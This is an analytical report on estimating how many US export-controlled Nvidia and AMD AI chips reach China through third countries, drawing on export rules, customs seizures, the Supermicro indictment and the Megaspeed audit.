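# Estimating how many export-controlled AI chips reach China through third countries

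## What counts as a leaked chip, and in what units is it measured?

Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to export advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China and has refused it by default. Chips have still reached Chinese buyers, often through companies in Singapore, Malaysia and other third countries. No official count exists. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces the controls, had no reliable way of knowing where exported chips were supposed to be, according to *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Researchers have instead estimated the number from indictments, trade records, black-market reporting and the disclosures of Chinese AI developers. *Diversion and resale* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research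 group that tracks the computing power behind AI, gives a central estimate of 660,000 "H100-equivalents" smuggled by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total AI computing capacity. Interpreting that figure requires knowing what the estimators counted as smuggled and what an H100-equivalent is.

An AI chip is a processor that carries out very large numbers of multiplications and additions at once, which is most of the work in training and running a neural network. The chips covered here are mainly graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia, with some from its rival AMD. Training a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, takes so much computation that developers split it across many chips running in parallel. In October 2023 CNAS put the number needed at thousands or even tens of thousands. The need has grown since then. The computing power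 used to train frontier models has risen about fivefold a year since 2020, according to *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), a report from another think tank, the Institute for Progress (IFP). A laboratory can use fewer or older chips, but training then takes longer and costs more.

How much a leak matters depends on its scale. C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, reviewed Chinese procurement contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026 for *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips for about $1.7 million. Those purchases are evidence that the controls leak, but they involve far too few chips to train a frontier model.

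### Which chips the United States restricts

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) took effect that October. It created one control category for high-performance chips and another for computers that contain them. Exporters needed a licence to send either to China, and the bureau reviewed most applications under a presumption of denial. It cited China's military modernization, including the design of nuclear weapons, and the surveillance of Chinese citizens as its reasons.

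The 2022 test combined a chip's processing performance with its interconnect speed, the rate at which it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia's A100 and H100 failed it. Nvidia then developed versions for the Chinese market, the A800 and H800, that stayed under the interconnect limit. BIS came to believe that such chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability", according to a guide to the next round of rules from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

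In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced interconnect speed with two other measures. Total processing performance (TPP) is, roughly, a chip's operations per second multiplied by the bit length of those operations. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic circuits in square millimetres. According to CSET's summary, a data center chip needs a regular licence if its TPP is 4,800 or more, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. Export Compliance Daily reported that officials said the density threshold would capture the A800 and H800.

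The 2023 rule also extended the chip controls to 43 more countries, most of them in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia. It covered companies headquartered in China wherever they operate, so sending an H100 to a Tencent subsidiary in Germany now required a licence.

Nvidia responded with the H20, which fell below the new thresholds. On April 9, 2025, the US government told the company that the H20 also needed a licence, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments (Nvidia, 2025). The requirement also covered AMD's MI308, according to Fortune (2025). In July, Nvidia announced that the government had assured it that licences would be granted, and the government issued them in August, according to Nvidia's annual report. The licence requirement remained in place. China then restricted H20 imports.

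On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government, with the same terms for AMD's MI325X, according to JD Supra. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on January 15. BIS now reviews applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. A maker may ship to China at most half the volume of a product that it ships to US customers, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips before they leave. The presumption of denial still applies to re-exports from third countries and to Chinese-headquartered companies abroad. A company can therefore lawfully ship an H200 from the United States to Shanghai under licence, but one that wants to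 re-export the same chip from Kuala Lumpur should expect to be refused a licence and would break the law by shipping without one.

| Nvidia chip | Position on sale to China |
|---|---|
| A100, H100 | Licence needed since October 2022; case-by-case review possible since January 2026 |
| A800, H800 | No licence needed until October 2023 |
| H20 | No licence needed until April 2025; US licences available again from August 2025 |
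| H200 | Licence needed from launch; case-by-case review since January 2026 |
| B200, B300 | Licence needed from launch; presumption of denial |

A chip's presence in China proves little unless its model and date of sale are known. For example, an H800 that arrived in the summer of 2023 was imported lawfully, but one that arrived a year later without a licence is contraband.

### From Nvidia to a buyer in China

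Nvidia designs its chips and has the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC make them. It sells many of them to server makers such as Supermicro or Dell, which build them into servers, commonly eight to a machine. A reseller or cloud company in, say, Malaysia buys the servers and names itself or a local client as the end user. Every sale up to this point may be legal. Diversion begins when that company hands the servers to a broker acting for someone who cannot legally receive them. The broker ships them on, perhaps through Hong Kong, and a vendor in China sells them to a technology company, a data center operator or a university. Epoch AI points out that selling export-controlled chips is not illegal within China, so the vendor runs little legal risk there.

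Transshipment means routing goods through an intermediate country. C4ADS (2026) traced 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth about $13.4 million, which would be a few hundred chips at roughly $30,000 each.

Chips change hands so many times that a seller may know its own customer but none of the later buyers. Nvidia's accounts do not establish where the chips end up either. In its report for the quarter to April 2026, Nvidia assigned revenue to regions by the headquarters of its direct customers, and cautioned that the end customer and shipping location may be elsewhere. If a Taiwanese manufacturer buys the chips, the revenue counts as Taiwanese wherever the finished server goes.

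A chip is diverted once it leaves for a Chinese buyer, but it is smuggled only if it arrives. If customs officers in Hong Kong stop a server on its way from a Malaysian warehouse to a Chinese buyer, the server has been diverted but not smuggled. Indictments and press investigations mostly document departures, so adding up their figures can overstate how many of those chips arrived.

### Smuggling, remote access and licensed sales

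Chinese developers can also use American-designed chips without smuggling any, and loose references to chips "getting to China" often don't distinguish between the routes.

Smuggling means physically bringing a controlled chip into China in breach of US export controls, whether in one person's luggage or in a container of servers with false papers.

A Chinese company can use controlled chips remotely, without moving them, by renting capacity in a data center in Malaysia or Japan, sending its code and data over the network, and downloading the trained model. The 2023 rule stopped Chinese-headquartered companies from freely buying controlled chips for their own data centers abroad, but CSET noted at the time that they could still rent them from cloud providers headquartered elsewhere, including in the United States. According to Epoch AI, such renting was still generally legal in April 2026,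 subject to end-use restrictions and checks against sanctions lists.

Licensed sales are legal exports that BIS has approved, such as those of the H200, though Nvidia had earned no revenue from H200 licences by April 2026. Other, older sales needed no licence when they took place. By Epoch AI's count, these included almost $18 billion worth of H20s that China imported between the chip's introduction in 2024 and its restriction in April 2025.

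Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 covers only smuggling. The full contribution of the offshore routes also includes remote access, and China's total supply includes lawful imports and domestic production too. Some cases don't fit neatly into one category. If a Chinese-owned company in Singapore buys H100s without the required licence and runs them in Malaysia for its parent, it breaks the export rules, but no chips enter China, so a count of smuggled chips should exclude them.

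### Chips, dollars and H100-equivalents

The simplest unit is the chip, and it is a poor one, since a new chip can do several times the work of an old one. Estimators therefore convert to H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100s that would match a given set of chips. Epoch AI makes the comparison by dense 8-bit operations per second, "dense" meaning that the chip gets no credit for skipping zeros in the calculation. For each model,

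H100e = number of chips × (operations per second of that model ÷ operations per second of an H100),

and the total for a mixed batch is the sum over the models in it.

One prosecution in Epoch AI's list concerns 400 A100s, a model from the generation before the H100. Together they equal 126 H100 equivalents (H100e), or 0.315 each. An alleged shortfall at the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, at the other end of the list, involves about 50,000 chips, four-fifths of them B200s from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. These chips total about 111,000 H100e, an average of 2.2 each. If the remaining 10,000 are Hopper-generation chips worth one H100e each, the 40,000 B200s account for 101,000 H100e, or about 2.5 each, so one B200 equals about eight A100s. The Megaspeed batch is therefore 125 times the size of the A100 batch by number of chips, but nearly 900 times by computing capacity.

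The choice of unit also changes the trend. Epoch AI's central estimates of smuggled chips rise by two-thirds, from 169,000 in 2024 to 280,000 in 2025. Measured in H100e, they triple, from 159,000 to 480,000, because Epoch AI assumes that Blackwells made up about half of what smugglers moved in 2025.

H100e measures arithmetic speed and ignores memory and the links between chips. An H200 counts as one H100e although it has more and faster memory than an H100. The unit understates the H20 even more, because Nvidia cut that chip's arithmetic speed to meet the 2023 thresholds but gave it fast memory, which matters a great deal when a finished model is answering users. BIS evidently does not consider one number enough, since its January 2026 rule limits memory bandwidth as well as TPP. Arithmetic speed is the more relevant quantity for estimating how much training the smuggled chips could support,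 and H100e is a reasonable unit for that purpose as long as nobody takes it for a full description of the hardware.

Dollar totals are harder to convert into chip counts because they can reflect different prices. Prosecutors often describe a scheme by the value of the servers, while reporters describe the black market by what buyers pay. Epoch AI estimates that resale prices in China could be 1.5 to 2 times the maker's price. An industry executive gave a lower markup, 30 to 50%, in The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia’s gear*. IFP found H200 prices of $30,000 to $34,000 on American online markets. If the maker charges $30,000 per chip, the low end of that range, a $300 million seizure or sales ledger represents 10,000 chips at the maker's price, about 7,700 at a 30% markup, and 5,000 at twice the maker's price.

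Dollar figures can be compared only when their price basis is stated. Two of the largest are the $2.5 billion of servers in a US indictment of Supermicro employees and the $1 billion of chips that the *Financial Times* found on sale in China in mid-2025. Epoch AI lists the servers at the maker's price and the chips at resale value. If the resale markup is 1.5 to 2 times, the chips would be worth $500 million to $670 million at the maker's price. Server prices also cover CPUs, memory and networking parts as well as AI chips, so dividing a server total by the price of a bare GPU overstates the number of chips.

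### Simulations, medians and intervals

Even with a good unit, most inputs to an estimate are uncertain, and researchers usually handle this with a Monte Carlo simulation. Suppose investigators have documented 100,000 smuggled chips, but nobody knows what share of the true total that is. If it is 80%, the total is 125,000. At 25% it is 400,000, and at 10% it is a million. The researcher specifies a range for the share and how likely each part of that range is. A computer then draws a value at random, calculates the total, and repeats this thousands of times. Half of the resulting totals are above the median and half are below. Cutting off the lowest 5% and the highest 5% leaves the 90% interval, which the researchers think has a 90% chance of containing the true total.

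Results of this kind tend to be lopsided, because dividing by a small detection rate produces very large totals. Epoch AI's 90% interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e, extending much further above the median of 660,000 than below it. The width of the interval comes from the ranges that the researchers chose for their inputs, partly by judgment, and not from the size of a random sample, as the margin of error in an opinion poll does. If those ranges are wrong, running more draws will not correct them.

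The medians of skewed distributions also don't sum to the median of the total. Epoch AI's medians for 2024 and 2025 sum to 639,000 H100e, but its median for the two years together is 663,000 before rounding, because the simulation adds the two years within each draw and then takes the median of those sums.

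## How much smuggling have seizures and prosecutions documented?

Customs seizures and criminal cases are the most concrete evidence of chip smuggling because they come with server counts or invoice totals. Two seizures that Malaysia announced in 2026 were worth about $25 million together, while one US indictment from March of that year concerns $2.5 billion of servers. Epoch AI added up the publicly alleged cases through the end of 2025 and reached about 157,000 chips, with computing capacity equivalent to 282,000 H100s. Two cases account for almost nine-tenths of that capacity.

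### What customs officers have stopped

On June 5, 2026, officers at Kuala Lumpur International Airport inspected a consignment in the free trade zone, where goods can pass through Malaysia without formally entering it. The paperwork described the goods as "computer components", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026), but the officers found 72 servers containing advanced AI chips. Customs valued the servers at 52.9 million ringgit (about $13 million), which includes duties and taxes, according to The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026).

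On October 15, officers at the same airport found another 30 servers under a similar false description. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) values them at about 50 million ringgit, and AsiaOne's *AI chips worth $15.5m seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says* (2026) gives a more exact 49.5 million, or about $12.1 million. Both shipments were in transit from one Asian country to another without the permit Malaysia has required since 2025. Officials named neither country. China is the most likely destination, given how much buyers there will pay, but Malaysia has published nothing that establishes this.

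Customs suspects one syndicate of at least five such attempts, with seizures worth more than 100 million ringgit in total. The June and October shipments alone come to 102.4 million, so the others must have been small, unless officials rounded the total down substantially.

Malaysia has not said how many chips the servers held. If each held the usual eight, the two seizures would total 816 chips. The June servers were worth about $180,000 each and the October ones about $400,000, which may mean that the second batch held newer chips, though customs valuations are only a rough indication of what hardware the servers contain.

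American authorities have also stopped shipments. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes a Florida case in which law enforcement disrupted two smuggling attempts, one involving ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers with H100s and the other 50 H200s. In a separate case, prosecutors allege that three people used false buyers in Thailand to order 750 servers for $170 million in October 2023. About 600 of the servers contained chips that needed a licence for export to China. The order was worth almost seven times as much as the two Malaysian seizures, but a company's compliance controls blocked the sale, so it put no chips in China. A second order for 500 servers also failed.

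Estimating total smuggling from seizures requires knowing what share customs officers catch, and nobody has measured that share. If they caught 1% of the traffic by value, $25 million of seizures would imply $2.5 billion of attempted smuggling, but only $250 million if they caught 10%.

Officers choose which cargo to inspect, often because something about a shipment looks wrong, so inspections are not a random sample. The two Malaysian seizures involved one airport and probably one syndicate, which makes them closer to one observation than to two. More seizures in a given year could reflect more smuggling or more inspection, and before 2025 Malaysian officers had no permit rule to enforce for these chips.

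Seizures are also a poor guide to the largest schemes. A smuggler who labels AI servers as components risks exposure every time an officer opens a box. But in the biggest alleged scheme, the reported buyer imported its servers under the trade code for AI servers, so a customs officer checking the cargo against the declaration would have found nothing wrong. Epoch AI points out that detecting smuggling is easier than intercepting it, because catching a repeat offender once can reveal years of earlier transactions. This gives prosecutors an advantage over border officials.

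### The Supermicro indictment

In March 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed an indictment against three people connected with Supermicro, a Californian server maker that is not itself a defendant. The defendants are Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder who then sat on its board; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* lists three charges against each man: conspiring to violate export-control law, to smuggle goods from the United States and to defraud the country.

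According to the indictment, Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They told executives at a Southeast Asian firm, which the indictment calls Company-1, to order servers from Supermicro and present the firm as the end user. Supermicro assembled many of the servers in the United States and sent them to its facilities in Taiwan. From there they went to Company-1, and a logistics company repacked them in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China.

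Supermicro's compliance staff and the Commerce Department both tried to check that the servers were where Company-1 said they were. Prosecutors allege that the conspirators filled warehouses with thousands of dummy servers, which were non-working replicas. Surveillance cameras allegedly recorded Sun and a broker using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto the dummies and their boxes before the Commerce Department's inspection. An auditor who counts boxes and checks serial numbers could therefore miss that a warehouse contains no working chips.

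The often-quoted $2.5 billion is what Company-1 spent on Supermicro servers in 2024 and 2025. The amount that went to China is less certain. Prosecutors say in the indictment, in a passage quoted by Epoch AI, that Company-1 could not have stored or used so many servers and that "most" of those it ordered at the defendants' direction went to China. They give a specific figure only for late April to mid-May 2025, when they say at least $510 million of servers reached China illegally. That is about a fifth of the $2.5 billion. Epoch AI assumes in its model that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion of the servers were diverted.

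The $510 million was unusually high for three weeks of trade. At that rate, the flow would come to almost $9 billion a year, far more than Company-1 bought in two years. The rush was probably an attempt to beat an upcoming US rule that would have required permits for AI chip sales to Thailand, where Company-1 reportedly operated. The Trump administration scrapped the rule before it took effect.

The Justice Department's announcement gives the servers' dollar value but no chip count. Epoch AI converts the $2.5 billion into about 80,000 chips, which implies roughly $31,000 per chip or $250,000 per eight-chip server. It assumes half of the chips are B200s. Counting each B200 as about 2.5 H100e and each of the other chips as one gives an average of 1.75, close to the ratio behind Epoch AI's figure of 141,000 H100e. But at $400,000 per server, about the value Malaysian customs assigned to those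 in the October shipment, $2.5 billion would buy only 50,000 chips.

Official descriptions of the servers do little to narrow this down. In the Justice Department's announcement, an FBI official refers to "hundreds of servers", but $2.5 billion would buy 10,000 servers at $250,000 each. The thousands of dummy servers are more consistent with the larger number.

#### OBON and the power check

Bloomberg reported in May 2026 that Company-1 was OBON, a little-known company in Bangkok, and that some of the servers allegedly went to the Chinese technology company Alibaba. The report, which The Star ran as *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026), relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter. Alibaba denied any involvement and said it had never used banned Nvidia chips in its data centers. Bloomberg could not reach OBON. US authorities have not publicly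 accused either company of wrongdoing.

Trade records support identifying Company-1 as OBON. According to the indictment, rapidly growing sales to Company-1, which reached nearly $100 million in the quarter to June 2024, led Supermicro to audit the customer and pause shipments that October. OBON's imports of AI servers fell steeply at the same time. They recovered in 2025 and climbed sharply in April and May, when prosecutors say the $510 million of servers was diverted. They slowed again before Supermicro ordered another review that summer. Several days after that review, in August 2025, BIS asked for a hold on all shipments to Company-1.

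Electricity is a separate check on whether OBON could have used the servers itself. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, calculates that $2.5 billion worth would need more than 100 megawatts of data center capacity. Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts of capacity in total. Dividing 100 megawatts by Epoch AI's figure of 80,000 chips gives 1.25 kilowatts per chip, a reasonable allowance for the chip, its share of the rest of the server and some cooling. If Thailand's total were 300 megawatts, OBON would have needed a third of it. In 2024, the company had announced plans for a small data center in Bangkok.

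The power check is good evidence that most of the servers were not running in Thailand, but much weaker evidence that they were in China, because servers stored in a warehouse draw no power and OBON could in principle have passed them to a data center in another country. Prosecutors rely on other evidence that the servers went to China, including encrypted messages in which the defendants, Company-1's executives and the brokers allegedly discussed where in China to send them.

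#### Where the case stands

Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026 to four counts covering export controls, smuggling, fraud against the United States and obstruction of justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). He did so under a deal with prosecutors and is due to be sentenced in September 2027, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty. His trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027, according to Patel's *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (2026).

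Accounts conflict on whether Chang has appeared in court. The Justice Department called him a fugitive in March, and Bloomberg reported in May that he had pleaded not guilty, but Constantin wrote in October that Chang had not appeared.

Sun's guilty plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed but much weaker evidence of its size, because someone can be guilty of conspiring to divert servers even if some of the servers on Company-1's invoices never reached China.

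### Smaller cases

The best-established number comes from the Hao Global case, one of the smaller ones. According to a plea deal, the authorities believe that 1,776 H100s reached China. It is the only case on Epoch AI's list for which Epoch cites a plea deal, and it makes up 0.6% of the documented total.

Prosecutors allege that Hon Ning "Matthew" Ho and Cham "Tony" Li set up a fake property company in Tampa, Florida, as a front for sending Nvidia chips to China through Thailand and Malaysia. Gerut reports that 400 A100s got through between October 2024 and January 2025. In the same case, law enforcement stopped ten supercomputers and 50 H200s. Epoch AI does not include these in its total because the attempts are known to have failed.

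Aperia, a Singaporean company, accounts for a much larger entry of about 10,000 H100s, which Epoch AI values at $250 million. It was one of Nvidia's first official cloud partners in Southeast Asia. Grunewald reports that its chief executive is accused of running a smuggling operation and has pleaded not guilty.

Epoch AI also lists about 5,600 H100s under the name Li Ming and about 1,600 under ALX Solutions, a company in El Monte, California. In August 2025, the United States charged two Chinese nationals in the ALX case with illegally shipping tens of millions of dollars' worth of chips through Malaysia and Singapore.

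### What the cases add up to

The table sets out Epoch AI's count with the legal position of each case.

| Case | Chips | H100e | Status |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Supermicro | about 80,000 | about 141,000 | One guilty plea; co-founder denies the charges |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | about 111,000 | Chips missing in an audit; company denies smuggling |
| Aperia | about 10,000 | about 10,000 | Chief executive has pleaded not guilty |
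| Li Ming | about 5,600 | about 5,600 | Alleged |
| Hao Global | 1,776 | 1,776 | Plea deal |
| ALX Solutions | about 1,600 | about 1,600 | Two people facing charges |
| Ho and Li | 400 | 126 | Alleged |
| Five sellers and carriers | about 9,300 | about 9,200 | Alleged |
| **Total** | **about 157,000** | **about 282,000** | |

The rows do not add up exactly because Epoch AI rounded the larger ones. Supermicro and Megaspeed together account for about 83% of the chips and 89% of the computing capacity (H100e). Their share of capacity is higher because only these two cases involve large numbers of Blackwells, while almost all the other chips on the list are H100s or A100s.

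The documented total depends mostly on how one treats two disputed entries. Without Megaspeed, it falls from the published 282,000 H100e to about 171,000. If the Supermicro entry also counts only the $510 million of servers for which prosecutors give a specific figure, converted at the same rate as the rest, that entry shrinks from 141,000 H100e to about 29,000. The total then falls to about 59,000, roughly a fifth of the published figure. That count is probably too strict, since the indictment alleges that most of Company-1's servers went to China. Still, the gap between 59,000 and 282,000 comes entirely from different readings of the same known cases, and neither figure includes undetected smuggling.

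Epoch AI says its total is neither an upper nor a lower bound. It could be too high because most of the allegations remain unproven in court and some of the chips may never have arrived in China. The total may also include some chips twice, since the five sellers and carriers could have obtained some of theirs from the larger schemes. Those five account for only about 9,200 H100e together, so any double counting would not change the total much.

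The total could be too low because it includes only schemes that prosecutors or journalists have found. Epoch AI considers it almost certain that the true quantity exceeds 300,000 H100e. That confidence comes from its assumptions about what share of smuggling is detected, and the cases alone would not justify it.

New cases keep adding alleged shipments from earlier years to the record. On October 1, 2026, five months after Epoch AI published its count, the US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced charges against Greg Lui, the owner of the Californian company EarthMade Computer. *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) reports that the alleged shipments went through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024. Two Malaysian shipping companies paid EarthMade more than $176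 million between January and October 2024.

The indictment describes one order of 27 servers for about $7.6 million, or $281,000 each. If that price was typical and each server held eight chips, $300 million would correspond to about 8,500 chips, nearly as many as in the Aperia case. A count of known cases at the end of 2024, or even in early 2026, would have missed all of these chips. A lawyer who specializes in export enforcement told Gerut that most investigations take years, so the documented figures for 2025 will probably keep rising.

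In August 2026, Taiwan indicted nine people for allegedly helping to forge documents to cover up illegal exports of AI servers to China. They reportedly include a senior Nvidia manager and two Supermicro employees, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026), which quotes the technology site Ars Technica. The chips were B300s, a Blackwell model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs*.

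One recent allegation is larger than the whole documented total. Two people who know a senior Megaspeed executive say she helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips, worth at least $7.5 billion, to China, according to reporting that Grunewald cites. These chips should not simply be added to Epoch AI's 157,000, because the claim rests on two people's accounts and nobody has established how far the shipments overlap with the chips that Megaspeed itself bought.

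## Did the chips missing from Megaspeed's data centers go to China?

Nobody has publicly traced any of Megaspeed's missing chips to China. The company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, and Nvidia found about 86,000 of them in an audit. Epoch AI includes the other 50,000 in its documented total. US officials suspect that some of Megaspeed's chips went to China, according to Grunewald. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports that the Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation. But the missing chips could also be in a warehouse, in transit or in another company's racks.

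### What Megaspeed bought, and from whom

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that installs Nvidia servers in Southeast Asian data centers and rents them out, including to Alibaba. From 2023 to November 2025, it imported hardware worth at least $4.6 billion, or about $34,000 per chip.

In November 2023, Megaspeed's ownership passed from a holding entity belonging to Alice Huang, a Megaspeed executive (no relation to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang), to a newly incorporated entity in Singapore, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026). Three weeks before the transfer, the United States had extended its chip controls to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate. Four days after the transfer, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. The company had very little money when it started.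 It ended 2023 with $5.7 million in cash and $33 million in assets, then raised billions of dollars to buy chips.

Who really owned Megaspeed affects whether its purchases were legal, but not where the hardware is now. Jensen Huang told the Senate that he remembered Megaspeed as a Singaporean company with a Singaporean owner, according to the transcript *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony U.S. Senate Committee on Banking* (Decoding Fox News, 2026).

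Megaspeed reportedly bought from Nvidia directly and from Aivres, the American affiliate of the Chinese server maker Inspur. Inspur is on the Entity List, a US trade blacklist, but US rules do not prohibit selling AI chips to Chinese firms inside the United States. Other companies could therefore sell chips to Aivres without a licence, and Aivres could sell servers to Megaspeed, which was Singaporean on paper. Each extra seller makes it harder for Nvidia to know how many of its chips Megaspeed received.

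### How the 50,000 gap arose

Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025 at the US government's request. It catalogued servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 chips, or 63% of the known imports.

Yet Nvidia told Bloomberg in mid-November 2025 that its inventory checks had found everything where it should be (Stanciuc 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). An incomplete list might explain the contradiction. Bloomberg found that the count Nvidia gave US officials of chips sold to Megaspeed through hardware partners was 50,000 too low. An inspector working from such a list could find every chip on it and still miss 50,000. Huang told senators that Nvidia's staff compare the inventory in a data center with what Nvidia shipped. For servers that came through Aivres, that comparison works only if Nvidia knows where Aivres sent them.

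Timing could also explain part of the gap. Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300s, a Blackwell model, in November 2025, according to Malaysian trade records that value them at about $787 million. The figure of 136,000 covers imports through that month, so it probably includes these chips. If they arrived after Nvidia's inspectors visited, they would explain 35% of the gap without any smuggling, leaving about 32,500 chips missing.

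The GB300s were shipped in November, even though Nvidia says it banned all sales and shipments to Megaspeed in June 2025 and has kept the ban in place. The Commerce Department has since let Nvidia send parts and replacement components, but the November shipment was worth about a sixth of all the hardware Megaspeed is known to have imported, far too much for routine repairs. A more likely explanation, which the Council on Foreign Relations points to, is that other Nvidia customers, potentially Aivres, continued to supply Megaspeed. Nvidia could then have followed its ban while its chips still arrived.

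### The evidence on each side

The most specific evidence against Nvidia's account comes from two data center operators. Nvidia told US officials that it had visited eight operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. This could have an innocent explanation. For example, the servers may have been moved before anyone asked, or an operator may have known the tenant by another name. But if Nvidia counted chips at those two operators that were never there, the 86,000 figure is too high and the gap is larger than 50,000. Nobody has published the number of chips attributed to each site, so the size of any error is unknown.

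Nvidia chief Jensen Huang testified that the company also became suspicious when Megaspeed would not let Nvidia inspect some servers still in their boxes, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). He said this led Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, to put Megaspeed on a no-ship list. Teter had given a White House official a different reason, bad publicity about Alice Huang, according to a person familiar with the call. The records request from US investigators may also have contributed. It came in May 2025, a month before the ban, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026).

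The refusal is suspicious, but it doesn't help much in counting chips. A company might hide boxes because they are empty or hold dummies, or because it plans to ship them elsewhere. It might also have a commercial reason, such as a customer's demand for secrecy.

Nvidia, however, said in December 2025 that it had checked more warehouses and found the missing equipment there. It later said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips, and in October 2026 Huang went further and said Nvidia had counted every one. If "substantially" all meant 98%, for example, about 2,700 chips would still be missing, more than the 1,776 in the Hao Global case.

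Nvidia has not said how many chips it found in the additional warehouses, so outsiders cannot check whether they add up to 50,000. Megaspeed categorically denies smuggling. In November 2026, the US government put the company on a trade blacklist, citing a significant risk that it was involved in diverting chips. The government has not published an estimate of how many chips may have been diverted.

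This evidence justifies suspicion about some of the chips but doesn't support any particular number. Nvidia's explanation is plausible, because a company that buys servers faster than it can install them will have some in storage. A list of what was in the warehouses would make that explanation much more convincing.

### What a credible count would need

A physical count can show that a chip has not been smuggled to China if, for example, an inspector finds it running in Malaysia with the right serial number. But a chip missing from the count could be almost anywhere, so its absence does not show that it was smuggled.

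The count should therefore begin with a complete list of serial numbers from the records of Nvidia, Aivres and every other company that supplied Megaspeed or its affiliates. Inspectors then need to match the list to the chips themselves. Labels on boxes are not enough because stickers can be moved, as was allegedly done with a hair dryer in the Supermicro case. Once a server is running, inspectors can read its chips' serial numbers electronically, and those readings are harder to fake than stickers.

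If inspectors visit the sites on different days, a dishonest owner can move servers between them and have the same ones counted twice. Inspectors should visit all the sites at once, or at least record serial numbers so they can spot duplicates. They also need a cut-off date for imports, or chips that arrive late, such as the GB300s, will look like missing chips.

Even a perfect count shows only where the chips were that day. A server counted in November could leave in December, so inspectors have to return, preferably without warning. Megaspeed's largest landlord has since dropped it as a tenant, so some hardware has probably moved since Nvidia's audit. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Nvidia has developed a technology called Fleet Intelligence to help identify where its chips are. It could reduce the need for visits, but a server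 that is switched off cannot transmit its location.

The inspector should also have no stake in the result. Nvidia has one, because a finding of large-scale diversion would expose it to legal and political trouble. In November 2026, Megaspeed announced its own audit of all its restricted chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. The Thai outlet posttoday's *Megaspeed ดึงทีมกฎหมายสหรัฐฯ ตรวจสต็อกชิป Nvidia ยันโปร่งใสไร้เอี่ยวจีน* (2026) reports that it hired an American law firm to count them. The firm may count accurately, but it works for the company under investigation. Its result would be more credible if US or Malaysian officials could check the serial numbers and revisit the sites.

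### Blackwell servers in Shanghai

Later in November 2026, Bloomberg reported that Blackwell hardware had been found at a large data center in Shanghai called the Yangtze River Delta Project. Raw Story's *Nvidia's most powerful banned chips turn up at Chinese site* (2026) summarizes the findings, which come from documents that two Chinese companies filed with regulators to secure financing. Shanghai Shuoyao pledged a GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 chips, as collateral for a loan of about $14 million. Shanghai Kezhan listed a GB200 server. A Tokyo firm owns most of Shanghai Kezhan, and the Chinese outlet Caixin says Alice Huang controls that firm.

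This is much better evidence of smuggling than a gap in an inventory, because it places identifiable hardware in China. It also weakens Huang's earlier argument that such racks, which can weigh more than 3,300 pounds, are too big to smuggle.

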